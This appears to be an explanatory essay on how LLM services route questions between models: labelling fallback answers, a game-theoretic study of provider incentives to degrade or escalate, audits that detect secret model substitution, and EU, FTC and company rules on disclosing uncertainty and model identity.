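A conversation that switches models because of low confidence should not stay on the fallback model, since low confidence usually concerns one question. Someone who asks for Adam Kalai's dissertation title and then wants a paragraph shortened doesn't need the expensive model for the second request. A switch caused by a flagged message is different, because the message remains in the conversation and would probably trigger the same check again. ChatGPT's message-by-message routing therefore suits low confidence better, provided that each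 answer has its own label.

Pausing to ask before switching models gives users a choice, but they won't tolerate it often. If a tenth of questions triggered a pause, someone who asked 30 questions a day would be interrupted three times. Switching automatically and showing a notice is probably the better default for harmless questions that are cheap to answer. The service could ask before an attempt that costs a dollar or takes ten minutes, and include an estimate of the chance of success if it has one.

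Anthropic's reason for charging for some blocked requests doesn't apply to a user who asks a hard question, because that user isn't attacking anything. The service still has to pay for the first model's rejected answer. It can spread that fee over all its prices or list it separately, but a bill that names only the second model should not include an unexplained charge for the first.

The API default also works well here. Some developers would rather get an abstention than an answer from a model they haven't tested, while others will accept any model that might help. The service can't tell which a developer prefers, so it makes sense to ask permission first.

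The last row of the table matters most for cascades like FrugalGPT, whose final model always answers. A low-confidence fallback should be able to end without an answer, as Claude's does.

### What a model label leaves out

Claude's label, like any model name, doesn't show how likely an answer is to be right. In the earlier three-model example, the most expensive model's answers to the easy question and the hopeless one would carry the same label.

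In a cascade, users who put more trust in answers labelled with the stronger model can end up trusting the less accurate ones. In the earlier example, where a small model passes 40 of 100 questions to a large one, the small model is wrong on 10 percent of the questions it keeps. The large model is wrong on 30 percent of those it receives, because it gets only the difficult ones. Knowing the large model's overall error rate of 15 percent wouldn't help users much, since that is only half its error rate on the questions it answers here.

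A notice such as "We used a more powerful model for this question" suggests a better answer, even when that model is unlikely to be right. Safety fallback avoids this problem because it switches to a less capable model, so the user has reason to expect a somewhat worse answer.

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, as happened with Fable's hidden safeguard. Goldman recalls that developers complained earlier in 2026 that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had made it perform worse.

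Sometimes several models contribute to an answer, so naming one isn't enough. If a safeguard interrupts Claude halfway through a streamed reply, the fallback model can continue from the partial text. The stream's opening event still names the original model, so an application that reads only that event will label the reply wrongly. Bricken and colleagues note that when a task is split among several agents, only the agent whose request was refused moves to the fallback model. The finished report may then contain one section written by a weaker model, and a single label at the top can't show which section that is.

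For the dissertation question, the reply suggested earlier could mention the change of model as well as the doubt: "Our usual model had low confidence in its answer, so we tried a stronger one, which also had low confidence. The university library's catalogue should list the title."

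## Provider incentives and the rules on disclosure

Telling the user that no model is likely to be right takes little effort, but it may prompt them to ask again or leave, and both cost the provider money. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) studies a closely related conflict as a game between a provider that chooses which model answers and a user who can ask again or give up.

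### The provider's choice and the user's reply

The provider has a standard model and a reasoning model. The reasoning model is more likely to solve a task, but each attempt takes longer and costs more to run. For model i, p_i is the chance that one attempt succeeds, t_i is the user's loss from waiting for it, and c_i is the provider's cost of running it. A solved task is worth V to the user. If the user gives up, the provider loses L, which reflects the risk of a cancelled subscription. The user pays a fixed subscription, so another attempt takes time but no extra money.

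1. The provider picks the model that gets the task first. If that is the standard model, the provider also sets s, the chance that the task moves to the reasoning model after a failure.
2. The user sees this policy and chooses how likely they are to give up after a failure.
3. The models keep trying until one succeeds or the user gives up.

The user tries to maximise the first of these amounts and the provider tries to minimise the second:

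user's payoff = V · P(task solved) − expected cost of waiting

provider's cost = expected cost of the attempts + L · P(user gives up)

Model i is worth the wait if p_i·V is greater than t_i. The user's best response depends on which of the two models meet this condition. In the table, model 1 is the standard model and model 2 is the reasoning model.

| Worth the wait | What the user does after a failure | Cheapest policy for the provider |
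|---|---|---|
| Both | Asks again | Whichever model has the lower c/p |
| Neither | Gives up | Standard model, unless L is above (c_2 − c_1)/(p_2 − p_1) |
| Only the reasoning model | Asks again if s is high enough | One model alone, or the standard model with the lowest s that keeps the user |
| Only the standard model | Asks again if s is low enough | Standard model alone if c_1/p_1 is below both L and c_2/p_2; otherwise it varies |

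The ratio c/p is the average cost of solving a task when the user keeps asking. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, so the provider pays for four.

Mahmood finds that in nearly all cases the provider does best with a fixed choice of model and no escalation. As long as the user's behaviour stays the same, the provider's cost only rises or only falls as s increases, so it is lowest when s is 0 or 1. A value in between can be better only if it changes what the user does. The savings from cascades reported earlier are consistent with this result, because in those cascades the first answer provides information about the question. In the game, a failure leaves both models' chances of success unchanged.

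### A worked example

Suppose a solved task is worth $1 to the user.

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Cost of the wait to the user, per attempt | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Cost to the provider, per attempt | $0.01 | $0.08 |
| Average number of attempts | 4 | 1.25 |
| Provider's total cost | $0.04 | $0.10 |
| User's payoff | $0.60 | $0.75 |

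Both models are worth the wait, so the user keeps asking until the task is solved. The provider saves $0.06 by using the standard model, but the user loses $0.15. This conflict arises whenever both models are worth the wait and one has the lower c/p while the other has the lower t/p.

The conflict gets worse if only the reasoning model is worth the wait. Suppose the waits cost the user $0.30 and $0.40 per attempt. One attempt by the standard model is then worth −$0.05 to the user, and going straight to the reasoning model is worth $0.50. A user who starts with the standard model will ask again only if s is at least

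0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) = 0.09

If losing the user costs the provider more than about $0.06, its cheapest policy is to start with the standard model and escalate to a better one after 9 percent of failures. That rate is just high enough to keep the user asking, because the user's expected payoff is then −$0.05, the same as from giving up after the first failure.

The provider can even gain by making its service slower. Suppose that, in the original example, one abandoned task in 10,000 costs the provider a subscriber worth $200, so L is $0.02. If the provider slows the standard model until each wait costs the user slightly more than $0.25, the user gives up after one failure. The provider's cost falls from $0.04 to $0.01 + 0.75 × $0.02 = $0.025, and the user's payoff falls from $0.60 to just below zero.

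Mahmood proves that slowing both models past this point never raises the provider's cost if L is no higher than the lower of the two c/p values, which is $0.04 here. If L is higher, slowing them loses money. For a $200 subscriber, that limit equals one cancellation per 5,000 abandoned tasks, so slowing wouldn't pay on tasks this cheap unless users were very reluctant to leave. The provider has more incentive to slow the models on hard tasks that users care about, because c/p grows as p falls. Mahmood suggests three protections: users who are ready to cancel, a guarantee from the provider, and an option for users to bypass routing and pick the model themselves.

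### What the game leaves out

The provider in this game cannot abstain, which matters most when neither model is likely to be right. Suppose the models' chances of a right answer are 0.05 and 0.08, with the costs in the table. Neither is worth the user's wait, and the provider uses the standard model unless losing the user costs more than about $2.33 ($0.07/0.03). This is the cost-adjusted rule, with the loss of a customer in place of the value of a right answer. The user also prefers the standard model because it wastes less time, but would be better off with an immediate refusal.

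The game also assumes that users know when an answer is wrong. To relax this, let d be the share of wrong answers that the user notices, and suppose that an abstention is as likely to drive the user away as a noticed error. With L at $0.02,

cost of abstaining = $0.02

cost of answering = $0.01 + 0.95 · d · $0.02

Answering costs the provider $0.029 if the user notices every error and $0.01 if the user notices none. Declining is cheaper in the first case, but answering saves money whenever the user would notice fewer than about 53 percent of the errors. Hardly anyone would notice a wrong dissertation title, so a provider that considers only these costs would give one rather than decline.

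Reputation can change this calculation. L is a fixed loss from one user and one task, but a hidden practice that becomes public can drive away many customers at once. Anthropic reversed its hidden safeguard on Fable 5 within a day of the first complaints.

Competition has a less certain effect. It raises L by giving users other services to switch to, but users can reward an honest service only if they can recognise one. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study preferred false answers to refusals when they rated single replies, so a rival could also win customers by guessing more.

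Mahmood lists other simplifications. In practice, users rarely know the provider's policy, and neither side knows V and L exactly. The chance of success can also change between attempts. Under pay-per-call pricing, retries bring in revenue, which could make a weak model more profitable than it looks here.

### Detecting a model that the customer didn't order

A provider may secretly send some of a developer's requests to a cheaper model than the one the developer paid for. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, evaluated several ways to detect this, including statistical tests on the replies, benchmark scores and token probabilities. They considered providers that compress the model, substitute another at random, or evade benchmarks.

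Honest providers make detection difficult because they run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for these differences and needs only the text of the replies. The auditor runs a local copy of the advertised model on each reply to measure how improbable it finds every token. This gives each reply a score:

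z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. The auditor finds the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) at which the scores add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift all the replies together. Replies from another model still tend to stand out individually, so the auditor counts those with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the advertised model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

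The researchers tested the method on 26 honest services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, two models with public weights. For each service, at most 6.9 percent of simulated audits raised a false alarm. They then mixed in replies from other models. The table shows how often audits of 200 requests detected the substitution when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and replies could be up to 400 tokens long.

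| Substitute | 5% of replies | 10% of replies | 25% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The test easily detects a model from another family but can miss the previous release of the same model almost completely. How a provider runs a model also affects detection, since the last two rows involve the same substitute. Two older tests, adapted and calibrated to allow for the same range of honest settings, detected none of the main substitutes at 10 percent in short replies.

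One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes of computing, but a single alarm is weak evidence. If one service in 20 cheated, and the audit caught every cheat but also flagged 6.9 percent of honest services, more than half of the alarms would be false. Repeating the audit with new prompts would cut the false alarm rate to about 0.5 percent.

The method requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude. It tests a batch of replies as a whole and can't identify which ones came from another model. It also assumes that the provider substitutes at random. A provider that switched models only for hopeless questions might go undetected if the audit contained few such questions.

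A service that sells an "automatic" mode without naming a model makes no claim that can be audited this way. The researchers also created the mixtures themselves, so their results don't show how many providers substitute models.

Cai and colleagues discuss a stronger remedy, trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove which software ran. They would work even when the weights are secret, but the provider has to adopt them and accept some loss of performance.

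### What the law and company policies cover

Three kinds of rules bear on disclosure: the EU's AI Act; US consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces; and OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies' models should behave. None of them clearly requires a consumer service to tell users both that an answer is in doubt and which model wrote it.

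| Rule | Doubt about an answer | Identity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Only the system's general accuracy, and only for high-risk uses | No direct duty |
| AI Act, Article 50 | No | No, only that it is an AI |
| US law on deception | If silence misleads people in a way that matters | The same, and clearest when the service sold a named model |
| FTC's proposed statement on AI | Not for ordinary hallucinations | Possibly, if a hidden aim makes answers worse |
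| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes | No duty to announce a switch |
| Anthropic's constitution | Yes | Partly: Claude may keep it private but not deny it |

### The EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the Act's accuracy duties apply to high-risk uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit. Under the Commission's text of *Article 13*, the provider must give the deployer (the organisation using the system) instructions that include the system's expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. *Article 15* also requires the provider to declare the accuracy measures it used.

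A planned fallback to a weaker model looks like one of those circumstances, so a provider would be wise to describe it. But the duty concerns the system as a whole, so a recruiter could learn that the system is right 92 percent of the time without learning that its confidence about one applicant was only 0.55. The applicant, who isn't the deployer, has no right under these two articles to see either number.

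These duties are not yet in force. An amendment published on 24 July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026.

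Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers ordinary chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

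A service can meet both duties and still switch models without telling the user, or present a guess as fact. The user learns that a machine wrote the dissertation title, but not which model wrote it or that the title is probably wrong.

### US law on deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, as summarised in FTC (2016), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely both to mislead consumers who act reasonably and to affect their decisions. For a practice aimed at a particular group, such as patients, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would see it.

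Charging for one model and secretly supplying a cheaper one fits this test well, because the name is a claim about the product and probably influenced the purchase. The test is harder to apply to an "automatic" mode that promises no particular model. When a service does not disclose doubt about an answer, the outcome would depend on what it had led users to expect. Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that a warning can change what people do, which supports the second part of the test. A service that calculated a confidence of 0.05 and hid it would be harder to defend than one that never had an estimate.

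In July 2026, the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its announcement focused on companies that distort answers for undisclosed ideological reasons (FTC, 2026). Much of the statement concerns state AI laws, and it singles out Colorado's (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*).

The proposal's reasoning could apply beyond ideology. It says AI companies have led consumers to expect "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints." The law firm ZwillGen quotes its objection to "a worse output in service of another objective." Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes a similar passage about steering answers away from what users reasonably expect.

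The quoted wording does not make clear whether a router that secretly picks a weaker model to increase profit is serving another objective or working within resource constraints. The proposal treats hallucinations as technological limitations, so it would probably not require a warning on an ordinary wrong answer.

Companies could avoid the problem by disclosing their systems' aims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the disclosure must be prominent, not buried in the terms of service. By that standard, a help-page sentence about switching to "another available model" looks inadequate if the switch conflicts with what users expect.

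Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, objects that the proposal goes beyond the 1983 policy by assuming a promise of the best possible output, but supports the distinction between deliberate steering and hallucinations.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rules

OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, especially when an error could do serious harm. The first version, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

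This ranking sets only the order of the prices for right answers, abstentions and errors, not their size. With the other two prices as before, an error could cost $0.20 or $10 without changing the order. Ignoring fees, the threshold is 0.08 at $0.20 and 0.90 at $10. Two services could both follow the ranking, and one could give a doubtful answer that the other withholds.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to admit when it doesn't know something and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude may decline all or part of a task, but shouldn't secretly hold back effort or pass off a deliberately weakened answer as its best. When a company gives Claude another name in its product, Claude may decline to confirm which model it is but must not deny being Claude.

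Both documents cover what the model writes, but not what the company does around it. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would have weakened Claude's answers from outside, though Anthropic asks Claude not to secretly weaken them by its own choice. A model also can't disclose information it hasn't been given. If a router gives a question a confidence of 0.05 and sends it to the cheapest model anyway, that model may not have been given the score or the alternatives. The designer can add the score to the prompt, but a label produced by the service's own software is more dependable.

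These documents are voluntary, but a public promise can have legal weight in the US because the FTC's test covers what a company tells its customers. OpenAI has promised that Codex's safety check won't silently switch models. If it broke that promise, the FTC could compare what it did with what it said. A company that has promised nothing about switching is harder to challenge.
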